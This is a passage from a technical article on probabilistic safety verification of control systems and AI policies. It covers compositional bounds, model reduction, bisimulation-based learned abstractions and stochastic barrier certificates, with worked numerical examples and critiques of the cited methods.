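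Their gains are 0.99 for a room's own mismatch and 0.91 for its neighbours', so the small-gain condition holds for any number of rooms. If the building and its model start at the same temperatures, the article's formula bounds the probability that they ever differ by more than ε within T steps by

1 − (1 − ψ/ε²)ᵀ.

Rounding to the centre of a cell moves a temperature by at most 0.0025 degrees, which gives ψ of about 0.00005. With ε = 0.5 degrees, the chance that the building and its model differ by more than ε is at most 0.00019 per step, so they stay within half a degree of each other over 100 steps with probability at least 98%.

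This is a bound on the difference between two models. The article doesn't give a probability that all the rooms stay between 19 and 21 degrees, and the 98% doesn't lead to a useful one. The difference can be up to half a degree, so the model has to stay between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees to prove that the real room stays in range. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.21 degrees, so even a controller that aims exactly at 20 degrees misses this narrower range about 1.7% of the time. One room stays inside it for 100 steps with probability at most 0.18, and for 1,000 rooms the probability is practically zero.

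The network stays much closer to its model than the bound guarantees. The same noise acts on each room and on its model, so it cancels in their difference, and rounding is the only source of new error. At most 40% of a room's own difference and 10% of each neighbour's carry over to the next step. So as long as the temperatures stay within the grid, the differences cannot exceed 0.0025/(1 − 0.6) = 0.00625 degrees.

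This direct calculation also fills a gap in the general argument. Lavaei and colleagues claim that the error doesn't grow with the number of parts, because they define the overall mismatch as the largest mismatch of any part. Their proof assumes that the expected value of the largest mismatch is no greater than the largest expected mismatch, which is false in general. Suppose each of 1,000 rooms independently has a mismatch of 1 with probability 0.001, and otherwise 0. Every expected mismatch is 0.001, but the expected value of the largest is about 0.63. The claim still holds in the room example because the noise is added to the temperature, so the bound on the differences holds whatever value the noise takes. For noise that depends on the state, the claim would need another proof.

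### Adding up the failures

Even with an accurate model, keeping 1,000 rooms in range at once isn't easy. With a controller that always aims at 20 degrees, a room leaves the range from 19 to 21 degrees with probability 0.0000019 at each step, or about 0.0002 over 100 steps. The probability that all 1,000 rooms stay in range for those 100 steps is about 0.83. No controller can do better, because the noise alone causes these failures.

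A compositional proof usually combines the parts with the *union bound*, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. It would give 0.81 here, close to the exact 0.83. Most of the loss comes from the number of parts. If 1,000 subsystems each fail with probability at most 0.0001, the union bound shows only that the overall failure probability is at most 0.1. Independent failures would give 0.095, so the bound is nearly exact in that case. The bound is very loose if the parts tend to fail together, for instance in the same power cut, since the true probability could then be as low as 0.0001.

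Proving that the overall failure probability is at most 0.001 requires a bound of 0.000001 on each of the 1,000 parts, and grids fine enough to achieve it. For an interval model of one vehicle speed, the worst-case calculation above required about 4,000 cells for a gap of 0.01 over ten steps. A gap of 0.000001 would require about 40 million cells. For parts with two such speeds, it would require about 80 million cells per axis, or 6 × 10¹⁵ cells per part.

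If the permitted overall error stays fixed while the number of parts N grows, the number of cells per axis generally has to grow in proportion to N, so a part with d variables needs a number of cells proportional to Nᵈ. This is still far slower than exponential growth in the total number of variables, but the total computation grows in proportion to N only if the error permitted for each part can stay the same. Real systems may need far fewer cells than this worst case, as the six-variable benchmark did.

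### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists have a parallel tradition for models that are finite from the start, such as those of communication protocols. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, the verifier proves that one component guarantees a property, then assumes that property when checking the next component.

Suppose a sensor has to warn a brake controller about an obstacle. The vehicle stops with probability 0.99 if the warning is on time and 0.5 if it is late. The controller's model alone doesn't determine how often warnings are late, so the worst-case stopping probability is 0.5. A separate analysis of the sensor proves that warnings are late with probability at most 0.02. With this bound, the worst-case stopping probability is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.98. If each component has 10,000 states, the verifier examines about 20,000 states instead of up to 100 million in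 a joint model.

Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Qu published a method of this kind for probabilistic systems in 2010 and another in 2013, which Lavaei and colleagues describe as based on multi-objective model checking. Multi-objective model checking analyses several probabilities at once. In the example, it is used to find the lowest probability of stopping among all behaviours in which warnings are late at most 2% of the time. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* are more recent articles that continue this work.

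The assumption must be weak enough for the sensor to satisfy, strong enough for the controller's proof, and much simpler than the sensor itself. Such an assumption is hard to find, and none exists when one component's behaviour affects its neighbour in thousands of different ways.

### Parts in sequence

A robot that crosses one room after another poses an easier problem, because it is only ever in one room at a time. Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023) study models of this kind in *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*. A *string diagram* shows small decision processes as boxes with entrances and exits, and wires connect the exit of one box to the entrance of another. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) gives a bottom-up algorithm that solves each box separately and then combines the solutions along the diagram.

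The best action inside a box may depend on what comes after it. Say a robot can leave a room by a main door or a side door. Moving slowly, it reaches the main door with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks down. Moving fast, it reaches the main door with probability 0.5 and the side door with probability 0.49. If success is certain beyond the main door and has probability 0.5 beyond the side door, moving slowly is better, at 0.9 against 0.745. If the probability of success beyond the side door is 0.95 instead, moving fast is better, at 0.97 against 0.9. The solution of the box therefore has to keep both options, as a *Pareto curve*. This is the set of outcomes that no other policy beats for every exit at once. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) uses this approach.

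If a hundred rooms are identical, the verifier can solve one and reuse the result. Composing subsystems in sequence adds their state counts, but variables that change at the same time multiply the number of states. String diagrams of this kind can therefore make a long task such as a delivery through many rooms tractable, but they don't reduce the number of states in a single box with twenty interacting variables.

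### Tasks that don't split

Nazeri and colleagues point out that the benefits of composition depend on the size of the parts, the conditions on their connections and the specifications that the composition rule supports. A requirement that every room stay in range splits perfectly into requirements on single rooms, but a limit on the building's total power use doesn't.

Suppose each of 1,000 heaters independently uses 1 kW on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 kW, and the building may use up to 1,030 kW. The total has a standard deviation of only 6.3 kW, so if each heater's power use is normally distributed, the total exceeds the limit with a probability of about one in a million. The verifier could split the requirement by allowing each heater 1.03 kW, but each heater would exceed that 44% of the time, and the proof would fail even though the building almost never exceeds its limit.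 Avoiding collisions between vehicles is similarly hard to split because it depends on pairs of positions. Giving each vehicle its own lane splits the requirement, but then the proof covers only vehicles that never change lanes.

Weak coupling can also fail. The room example works because heat flow averages temperatures, so small errors shrink. In software, two nearly equal values on either side of a threshold can lead to different actions, so the gain can be unbounded. The programs that exchange such values may then have to stay in one part to be safe. If enough of the system ends up in that part, its grid is as large as the one the method was supposed to avoid.

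### One policy acting on every part

Lavaei and colleagues construct a separate controller for each part in their articles. In the dissipativity article, they require every part to depend only on its own control input, since otherwise the controllers would connect the parts in new ways. An AI system that runs the whole building breaks this condition if it reads all 1,000 temperatures and sets all 1,000 heaters. Two rooms on opposite sides of the ring, which barely affect each other physically, can then do so in a single step through the policy.

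One way to handle this is to include the policy in the small-gain calculation. In the room model, changing a heater's setting by 0.01 changes the room's next temperature by about 0.15 degrees. The physical connections already carry over up to 60% of the largest error, which leaves 40% for the policy. So if a heater responds equally to all 1,000 temperatures, a one-degree change in any one of them may change its setting by at most about 0.00003. A simple rule might meet this limit, but training a neural network does not ensure that the network will.

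Another way is to treat the policy as an adversary in every part. The guarantee then falls to zero, as it did for the vehicle and the wall, because the adversary can turn off a heater, and a room at 20 degrees drops to 11.6 in one step without heating. A verified local rule could prevent this by overriding any setting that would take its room out of range. The proof would then depend on the local rules, and the network's policy could be arbitrarily complicated.

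Such local rules protect only requirements that can be split among the subsystems. In the power limit example, the heaters' random variations largely cancel out because they are independent. But a single policy controlling all the heaters could turn them up at the same moment and exceed the limit, even though each setting satisfies its local rule. The union bound remains valid under a common policy because it doesn't need independence, but the verifier can no longer use independence to show that a joint failure is unlikely.

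### World models written in pieces

Some proposals for verifying AI have people write world models by combining smaller models. Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, a funding page for a project led by Jade Master, proposes using *stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets*. A Petri net has places that hold tokens and transitions that move tokens between places. In a coloured net, each token carries data, such as a lorry's position and load. In the stochastic dynamic version, these data evolve continuously under random disturbances, and random events can trigger transitions. The page lists self-driving cars, power grids, supply chains and epidemics as applications.

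The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has given the project £279,000 as part of its Safeguarded AI programme. According to the page, the nets can scale to real-world problems because they are compositional. So far, the team has developed an initial approach to checking them with Monte Carlo optimization, which relies on random sampling. Its next steps include a logic for safety requirements and theorems on composition to manage the "state space explosion", so the central difficulty remains unsolved. David Dalrymple, a leading advocate of verifying AI against world models, also regards compositional world-modelling as the hard part.

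A compositional language makes a model easier to write and to check by reading, because an expert on ports can model the port and an expert on railways can model the railway. Connecting the two models still multiplies their numbers of states. Even when tokens carry no data, 100 identical ones can be distributed over ten places in about 4 trillion ways. Verifying the port and the railway separately requires a short description of how each can affect the other, and a proof that delays passing back and forth between them die out.

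## Small models that stand in for large ones

Composition keeps every variable and divides them among several models. An engineer can also drop variables, for example by replacing a seven-variable model of a building with a two-variable one and gridding only the small model. A guarantee for the small model applies to the building only if the engineer can bound how much the two models' behavior can differ.

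### Keeping two models in step

Suppose a heated room has to stay within 0.5 degrees of its set temperature. Let x be the deviation from that temperature, u the heater setting and w a random disturbance. A draught z, which changes randomly from step to step, also affects the room:

next x = 0.5x + 0.1z + u + w

The present draught helps to predict the next temperature, so the state has two variables, x and z. A smaller model leaves out the draught:

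next xₛ = 0.5xₛ + u + w

If both models get the same heater setting and the same disturbance w, the gap between x and xₛ halves at each step and then changes by 0.1z, where z is the draught. A gap of at most 0.2 degrees stays within that limit as long as the size of z is at most 1, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. If the size of z exceeds 1 with probability 0.01 at each step, a gap within the limit has at most a 1% chance per step of exceeding it.

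Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016), in *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations*, turn this idea into a general definition. An *approximate simulation relation* is a set of matched pairs of states, one from each model, with two error terms. The first, ε, is the largest distance between the outputs of two matched states, where the output is the quantity the requirement is about. The second, δ, is the largest probability of losing the match in one step. For every matched pair and every input to the small model, the real system must have an input that keeps the next states matched with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, a pair matches if x and xₛ differ by at most 0.2 and the draught is at most 1, so ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.01.

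A result for the small model then carries over in two steps. The verifier first enlarges the unsafe set by ε on every side, so the small model has to stay within 0.3 degrees instead of 0.5. After computing the probability of that, the verifier subtracts the chance of losing the match at any time, which over T steps is at most

1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ.

For six steps this is 0.059. The result is a sound lower bound for the real room.

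The engineer can reduce δ by accepting a larger ε. If the match allows draughts up to 1.5, ε rises to 0.3, but δ falls to about 0.0001 for normally distributed draughts. Over 100 steps, the chance of losing the match falls from 0.63 to 0.01, but the small model has to stay within 0.2 degrees.

The two models can also use different heater settings. If a sensor measures the draught, the real heater can offset it, so the two temperatures never separate. Haesaert and colleagues call the rule that translates the small model's input into a real one an *interface function*. The building's controller therefore runs the small model alongside the building and translates the small model's inputs at every step.

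The theorem treats a lost match as a failure, although the controller can often recover. Haesaert and colleagues ran a test in which a two-variable model without noise stood in for a three-variable model of two office zones, with ε = 0.16 and δ = 0.073. Under the theory, the match could be lost about 15 times over 200 steps. In the simulation it was lost four times, and each time the controller reset the small model to the building's current state and carried on.

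### From five variables to two, and from seven to two

Their second case study models an office with five variables, in which the occupants, the sun and the weather cause random changes. The air temperature has to stay within 0.5 degrees of its set value for six five-minute steps. The tool FAUST² gave no tight guarantee when they applied it to all five variables. They therefore reduced the model to two variables by balanced truncation, a standard method that keeps the combinations of variables that most affect how inputs influence outputs. To match the two models, they had to narrow the band from ±0.5 to ±0.2986 degrees.

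The table follows the success probability from the simulated building to the final guarantee.

| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building stays within ±0.5 degrees (simulation) | 0.999 |
| Small model stays within the narrower band (simulation) | 0.858 |
| Same probability, computed on a grid | 0.841 |
| After subtracting the grid's error bound | 0.743 |
| After subtracting the chance of losing the match | 0.684 |

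The narrower band lowers the guaranteed probability the most, by about 0.14. The grid's error bound lowers it by another 0.10, even though the grid had 26 million points for only two variables. The possible loss of the match lowers it by 0.06. The final bound is sound and far from trivial, but it allows a failure in almost one run out of three, while one run in a thousand failed in simulation.

For linear systems with normal noise, the conditions reduce to a single matrix inequality, so finding the match doesn't require a grid over the five variables. A solver can handle such inequalities for far more variables than a grid can. The exponential part of the work then depends only on the size of the small model.

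SySCoRe automates this approach. Abate and colleagues report that it reduced both the four-variable and the seven-variable versions of the building automation benchmark to two variables. The requirement was to keep one zone within 0.5 degrees of 20 degrees for six steps. For the four-variable version, with 4 million cells and 40 seconds of computing, the guaranteed probability from the best starting state was 0.973, with a δ of 0.0054. Without a filtering step that halves δ, the guarantee was 0.946. Both guarantees equal one minus five times the corresponding δ, so the chance of losing the match accounts for practically all of the shortfall from 1.

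The seven-variable version used 9 million cells, 71 seconds and 5.3 GB of memory, and its best guarantee was also 0.973. A grid of 9 million cells has about 3,000 cells per axis over two variables, but would have fewer than ten per axis over seven. IntervalMDP.jl used a factored grid of 4.9 million cells for all seven variables of the same benchmark, and took almost two hours to compute a lower bound that was below 10⁻¹⁰ for every starting state.

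The comparison favors SySCoRe by an unknown amount. Abate and colleagues warn that implementations of this benchmark use different equations and differ on whether it has a control input. A grid also has to be bounded, so IntervalMDP.jl probably counted a run as a failure if any of the seven variables left its range, whereas SySCoRe's requirement applied to only one temperature.

According to Abate and colleagues, SySCoRe's error does not grow linearly with the horizon, and the tool can give useful bounds even without a time limit. The slow approach to the loading bay, which eventually succeeds with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, shows how. If the recursion subtracts a δ of 0.01 at every backward step while the vehicle is under way, the result settles at 0.29/0.4 = 0.725. The loss is only 0.025 because the vehicle soon parks or crashes, after which the match no longer matters. A requirement to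 stay safe for a long time does not end early in this way. On the four-variable building, SySCoRe's best guarantee fell from 0.973 to 0.958 and then to 0.847 as the horizon grew.

Order reduction works well in these examples because the requirement concerns one temperature, which a few combinations of variables largely determine. The match can be poor even for small systems. In a three-variable example, *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (2017) obtained an ε of 1.2266 for an output that had to stay between −2 and 2, so the small model's output had to stay within ±0.77. If a requirement covers each of a thousand rooms, the output has a thousand components, and a two-variable model can't reproduce it.

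If order reduction leaves six or seven variables instead of two, factored grids could handle the reduced model. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore regard their method as complementary to order reduction. They expect the two together to reach higher dimensions than either alone, since gridding is still the limiting factor after reduction.

The theorem of Haesaert and colleagues also concerns a controller that the engineer designs on the small model and then transfers to the large one. It doesn't cover a neural network that already runs the building and reads all five variables, because the small model can't supply those inputs. The verifier would have to reduce the building and the network together, and the matrix inequality for linear systems doesn't apply to the combination.

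### Which states can merge

Balanced truncation applies to linear systems. *Bisimulation* is a more general criterion for compression. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same safety labels (such as "parked" or "crashed") and each action has the same probability of leading from either state to any given group of bisimilar states. If the model has rewards, those must match too.

For example, suppose the vehicle under way can be on a stretch with trees or a stretch with houses. From either stretch, it parks with probability 0.3 and crashes with probability 0.1. From the trees, it stays among the trees with probability 0.2 and reaches the houses with probability 0.4. From the houses, it reaches the trees with probability 0.5 and stays among the houses with probability 0.1. Both states therefore lead to "trees or houses" with probability 0.6, so they are bisimilar, and merging them gives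 back the three-state model of the slow approach without error.

Symmetry can make a model much smaller. For example, a system might have ten identical vehicles, each with its speed divided into eight cells, and fail when any vehicle's speed leaves its range. The joint grid has about 1.07 billion states. Exchanging the speeds of two vehicles does not change the probability of failure, so it is enough to track how many vehicles are in each cell, which takes only 19,448 states. For a hundred vehicles, this reduces the number of states from about 2 × 10⁹⁰ to about 26 billion. Composition would take even less computation if the vehicles were independent, but merging states also works when they interact, provided each one responds only to the number of vehicles at each speed.

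However, exact bisimulation is fragile. If all ten vehicles have slightly different masses, almost none of these states are still bisimilar. A *bisimulation metric* therefore measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. This distance is the largest difference between the two states over a family of properties, such as the probability of reaching a target or entering an unsafe set, discounted by a factor γ < 1 for each step of delay. It is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. If the family covers only labels, two states at a distance of 0.02 have discounted failure probabilities that differ by at most 0.02.

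A safety analysis needs this criterion because merging states that are a small distance apart changes every property in the family only slightly. Many learned models instead train their internal state to reconstruct the sensor readings. Suppose a robot's camera takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and a warning lamp covers four pixels. Always reconstructing the lamp as off adds at most 4/4,096, or about 0.001, to the mean squared error. If wallpaper fills the rest of the image, an error of 0.05 in each of its pixels adds about 0.0025. Training can therefore reduce the error more by improving the wallpaper than by getting the lamp right. A bisimulation metric separates states that differ in the lamp, because the lamp affects what happens next, and ignores differences in the wallpaper.

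### Learned finite models with an error bound

Computing a bisimulation metric is usually infeasible for a continuous system with unknown dynamics. Gelada and colleagues (2019) proposed a substitute in DeepMDP, a method that trains a small latent model by minimizing two errors that can be estimated from data. The *reward loss* compares the real reward with the latent model's prediction, and the *transition loss* compares the latent state the system moves to with the predicted one. Both are local losses, meaning they are averaged over the states the system visits. According to *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023), DeepMDP falls short for verification because it assumes a deterministic environment and gives no verifiable measure of confidence in the result.

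The auto-encoded decision processes in this line of work have finitely many latent states, so value iteration can verify them. An *auto-encoder* is a pair of functions, one that compresses its input and one that restores it. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) trains one on recorded behaviour. Its objective rewards a latent model for making the recorded next state, reward and action likely, and penalizes any divergence between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the real next state. Delgrange and colleagues list several weaknesses of this variational version, including that training could collapse, giving every real state the same latent state, and that the objective gave no guarantee on the two local losses. Their Wasserstein version includes those losses directly in the objective.

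A latent state in these models is a string of bits, and 14 bits give 16,384 states. The method reserves some of the bits for the safety labels, which it copies from the real state, so compression can't erase the fact that the vehicle has crashed.

The remaining bits often depend on each other, a problem that also limits factored models. Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which a system moves to a goal state with probability 0.5 and otherwise to one of two unsafe states. The best model with independent bits gives the goal bit and the unsafe bit a probability of 0.5 each, so it assigns a probability of 0.25 to states that are both goal and unsafe. Delgrange and colleagues avoid this by predicting the bits one at a time, each conditional on the earlier ones.

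The method also changes the policy. It starts from a neural network trained in the usual way and *distils* it into a second policy that sees only the latent state. For this distilled policy, the average bisimulation distance between a real state and its latent counterpart satisfies

average distance ≤ (L_R + γ L_P) / (1 − γ),

where L_R is the reward loss and L_P the transition loss. The form of the bound comes from a sum over time. The latent model makes an average error of L_R + γ L_P at each step, the discount multiplies the error made t steps later by γᵗ, and the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the sum is 100, so the losses have to be very small.

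Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control problems. The table gives the number of latent states and upper bounds on the two losses, which hold with high confidence given the data. The last column gives the formula's result for these losses with γ = 0.99, the discount they used for verification.

| Environment | State variables | Latent states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Bound on average distance |
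|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 39 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 56 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.650 | 68 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 15 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so all five bounds are vacuous for a safety probability. A bound of 0.05 would require a combined loss of about 0.0005. The best result, for LunarLander, is about 300 times larger.

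The models are small. LunarLander has eight state variables, so a grid with eight cells per axis would need 16.8 million cells. The learned model has 16,384 states, equivalent to only about 3.4 cells per axis. Yet the distilled policies performed nearly as well as the original networks, and sometimes better. This is good evidence that the latent states retain what the controller needs in ordinary operation. However, the performance figures are averages over 30 episodes, so a rare failure, such as one that occurs once in a thousand episodes, would almost never appear in them.

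Value iteration on the latent models gave discounted failure values of 0.032 for CartPole, 0.070 for LunarLander, 0.035 for Pendulum, 0.002 for Acrobot and 0 for MountainCar. Failure meant an unsafe position or angle in the first two, and not reaching the goal or a safe region in the other three. These values are exact for the latent model, but the vacuous bounds do not guarantee that they hold for the real environment. The discount also reduces the weight of late failures. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to occur at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the value.

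Tighter losses may need more latent states. Each added bit doubles the list of values, which reaches about a trillion entries for a 40-bit latent state. With learned compression, the list therefore still grows exponentially, but with the number of bits the safety question requires instead of the number of state variables. A safety question about a pole on a cart requires few bits.

### Average errors and rare states

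Even with tiny losses, the bound of Delgrange and colleagues would be weaker than the one for the office building, because the local losses are averages over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. In the work of Haesaert and colleagues, δ is a worst-case error, since their relation must hold for every matched pair and every allowed input.

Suppose a vehicle has worn brakes in one out of every thousand states it visits, and the compression drops the condition of the brakes. In those states the latent model predicts a safe stop, but the real vehicle hits a wall. If the model is perfect everywhere else, the transition loss is at most 0.001, and with γ = 0.99 the bound on the average distance is about 0.1. The bound is correct, but for a vehicle that starts with worn brakes, the model predicts a crash probability of 0 when the true probability is 1.

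Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for individual states, which has the same weakness. For two real states that share a latent state, it multiplies the average bound by the sum of their 1/ξ values, where ξ is the long-run probability of being in a state. If the system spends a thousandth of its time in each state, the factor is 2,000. In a continuous environment, a single point usually has probability zero, which makes the factor infinite. The bound is therefore informative only for states the system keeps returning to, such as a fixed starting position.

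The average bound can still support a claim about most states. If the average distance were 0.001, at most 10% of the visited states could have a distance of 0.01 or more. This bound may be enough for a machine whose failures are frequent and mild, but a safety case for rare and severe failures depends on that 10%.

Changing the policy also weakens the bound. If a new policy visits every combination of state and action at most c times as often as the old one, the average loss grows at most by a factor of c. But if it goes where the old policy never went, the data contain no information about the error there, and no finite c exists. Searching for the best policy in the latent model tends to cause this, because the search favours states whose value the model overestimates. Delgrange and colleagues state that the guarantees hold only for the distilled policy, not the original network, so the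 operator has to deploy the distilled policy and accept any loss of ability. That loss is negligible for balancing a pole, but a general AI system that could distinguish only 16,384 situations when choosing actions would lose most of its usefulness.

A worst-case guarantee for a learned model requires upper bounds on the largest loss over all states, which the same formula would turn into a bound on the distance at every state. Samples alone can't provide such bounds, since the worst state may lie between them. With a known limit on how fast the loss can change, a dense enough set of samples would suffice, but the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension n, as it does for a grid. The linear case avoids this because one matrix inequality covers all states at once, but neural networks have no equally simple counterpart.

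Both kinds of small model support guarantees only about the properties their designers chose to preserve. SySCoRe's reduced building model tracks the temperature of one zone, so a guarantee for a second zone requires a new reduction. An auto-encoded model keeps the safety labels exactly, but someone has to define them as a function of the real state. If toxic fumes are the hazard and no label covers them, states with and without fumes may share a latent state, and verifying the latent model will not reveal the difference. Adding labels fixes this but reduces compression, because states with different labels can never merge.

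## Certificate functions and simulation, which need no grid

Grid methods compute the failure probability from every state, and reduction methods do the same for a smaller model. A safety proof needs only one function that provably lies above the failure probability everywhere and is small where the system starts. An engineer with a fixed policy can instead estimate the failure probability by running the model many times. Neither approach has to store a value for each grid cell.

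### One function above the failure probability

The most common certificate function is the *stochastic barrier function*. It is a function B of the state that meets four conditions:

A certificate function B must satisfy B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x, B(x) ≤ η for every starting state x, B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x, and E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x) + c for every safe state x.

The last condition means that B rises by at most c per step on average. To get the bound, imagine freezing each run when it first enters the unsafe set. The average of B over all runs starts at no more than η and gains at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most η + cT. The failed runs each contribute at least 1 to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. Therefore

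probability of failure within T steps ≤ η + cT.

Mathiesen also proves this by induction over the backward recursion, showing that with k steps left, B(x) + ck is an upper bound on the true failure probability at every state x.

Suppose a heated room's temperature deviates by x degrees from its set value, and the next x is 0.5x + w, where w is normal noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The room starts within 0.1 degrees of the set value, and a deviation of 1 degree or more counts as failure. The certificate function B = x² is at most 0.01 at the start and at least 1 wherever the room has failed. Its average next value is 0.25x² + 0.01, which exceeds x² by at most 0.01. The probability of failure within ten steps is therefore at most 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.11, and higher powers of x give tighter bounds.

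| B | η | c | Failure bound over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| x⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.00036 | 0.0037 |
| x⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.000034 | 0.00034 |

The true failure probability is below 10⁻¹⁵, so all three bounds are loose, but the last would satisfy many engineers.

The same function works for a ring of 100 rooms that exchange heat. Suppose each room's next deviation is 40% of its own plus 5% of each neighbour's, plus noise, and let B be the sum of the rooms' x⁶ terms. Averaging between neighbours can't raise the sum of an even power, so η and c are at most 100 times the one-room values, and the failure bound is 0.034. The proof takes a few lines and holds even if the rooms' noise is correlated, because it uses only averages over each room's noise. Correlated noise would invalidate a factored grid model.

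The bound is weakest in the term cT. One number c has to cover every safe state at every step, so the bound adds the worst average rise in B each time, wherever the system is. As Mathiesen concludes, the bound deteriorates over long horizons, and it need not approach the true probability however much computing goes into finding B, whereas a grid abstraction approaches it as the cells shrink. But Mathiesen overstates the pessimism of cT by describing it as at least as pessimistic as restarting the system at every step in the safe state most likely to fail. A random walk between −1 and 1, with steps of standard deviation 0.1, fails about half the time on the next step from a state at the edge, yet B = x² gives it a c of only 0.01.

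The probability of ever failing, as a function of the state, is an ideal certificate because it meets all four conditions with c = 0. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) similarly proves, under certain assumptions, that barrier-like conditions with a discount factor are both necessary and sufficient for reach-avoid requirements that must hold from every state in a starting set. But the failure probability is the same function that a grid approximates, and it is not guaranteed to have a short formula.

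### Polynomials

A computer can search for B among polynomials. It can prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Let z be the list of all monomials (products of powers of the variables) of degree up to d. If the polynomial equals zᵀQz for a matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues, it is a sum of squares. Finding Q is a convex optimization problem, and a solution proves the inequality at every state without dividing the state space into cells.

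For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, Q has C(n+d, d) rows, the number of ways to choose d items from n + d. Bellman and Dreyfus's 252 coefficients come from the same formula with five variables and degree five.

| Variables | Rows of Q, degree 4 | Rows of Q, degree 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 28 |
| 6 | 28 | 924 |
| 10 | 66 | 8,008 |
| 20 | 231 | 230,230 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 1.7 billion |

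At a fixed degree, the number of rows grows as a power of n rather than exponentially, as a grid does, but this helps only if a low degree is enough. In Mathiesen's experiments, a useful guarantee typically took a degree of 12 or more. For a linear population model with two variables, the guaranteed safety probability was 0.691 at degree 4, 0.975 at degree 8 and 0.9998 at degree 15. Nonlinear dynamics raise the degree further, because the fourth condition substitutes the dynamics into B. With cubic dynamics and a B of degree 12, the result has degree 36, and for six variables Q has 134,596 rows.

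Polynomials also change too gradually to handle small obstacles well. In one two-variable test, the safe region contained two small obstacles, one close to the start, so B had to be at least 1 on each obstacle and small a short distance away. Even at degree 30, the best polynomial gave a guaranteed safety probability of only 0.075, while other kinds of function gave 0.93.

The certificate for the ring of rooms needed only 100 of the 1.7 billion coefficients in a general polynomial of degree 6. An engineer who can guess the right form can keep the search small. PRoTECT, the certificate tool in the ARCH competition, instead searches polynomials of several degrees in parallel, as Abate and colleagues describe.

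### Piecewise functions

Mathiesen makes B constant on each cell of a partition, so B can jump at an obstacle, which a polynomial can't do. Finding the best values is then a linear program, or a convex problem that gradient descent can solve with far less memory. The results below are for ten steps on a computer with 128 GB of memory, and the time includes bounding the transition probabilities.

| System | Variables | Polynomial guarantee (degree) | Cells | Piecewise guarantee | Piecewise time |
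|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with obstacles | 2 | 0.075 (30) | 5,890 | 0.929 | 5 min |
| Unicycle | 4 | 0 (4) | 2,400 | 0.998 | 34 min |
| Quadcopter | 6 | 0.900 (8) | 46,656 | 0.912 | 2.8 h |
| Quadcopter, with obstacles | 6 | 0 (8) | 46,656 | 0.900 | 2.9 h |
| Quadcopter | 8 | 0 (2) | 128,000 | 0.560 | 11.6 h |

The certificate handles eight variables, more than the factored grids did, but its guarantee of 0.560 still allows up to 44% of ten-step runs to fail. The partition has little more than four cells per axis, and a finer one would take more time and memory. The certificate still needs the full grid, because its transition bounds between cells are the same intervals as in an interval Markov decision process. It avoids only the recursion, since it needs one value per cell instead of a new list of values for every step.

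### Neural networks, easy to train and hard to check

A neural network can take shapes that a polynomial can't, and training one with ten or a hundred inputs is routine. The training program draws random states, measures how badly the network violates each condition there, and adjusts the weights. But the proof requires the conditions to hold at every state, not only the sampled ones.

Mathiesen's checker encloses the network between two linear functions on each cell. It discards the cell if the bounds settle the condition there, and otherwise cuts the cell in two. On three test systems with two or three variables, this search proved safety probabilities of 0.99997, 0.992 and 0.870. The same bounds on a uniform grid proved nothing, even with 96,000 cells for the three-variable car. But the number of cells in the search still multiplies with each added variable, which Mathiesen calls the *curse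 of partitioning*.

In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee trained neural networks to produce a closely related certificate for reach-avoid problems. It is based on the *supermartingale*, a random process whose expected next value is never above its present one, like a gambler's money in an unfavourable game. For a required success probability ρ, a *reach-avoid supermartingale* V is positive, at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe set. Outside the target, wherever V is below that level, its expected value must fall by at least some fixed ε per step.

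Dividing V by 1/(1 − ρ) gives a barrier function with η = 1 − ρ and c = 0, so the system fails with probability at most 1 − ρ, however long it runs. With probability 1, the system also eventually reaches either the target or the high level, because a nonnegative supermartingale converges to a finite value and so cannot keep decreasing by ε in expectation forever.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, explain how the check works. The verifier computes the expected decrease at one point of each cell and extends it to the whole cell with a Lipschitz constant K, which combines the steepness of V, the dynamics and the policy. If a cell has size τ, the decrease at its centre must exceed τK. (The distance here is the sum over all axes, so the cell's half-width along each axis is τ/n.)

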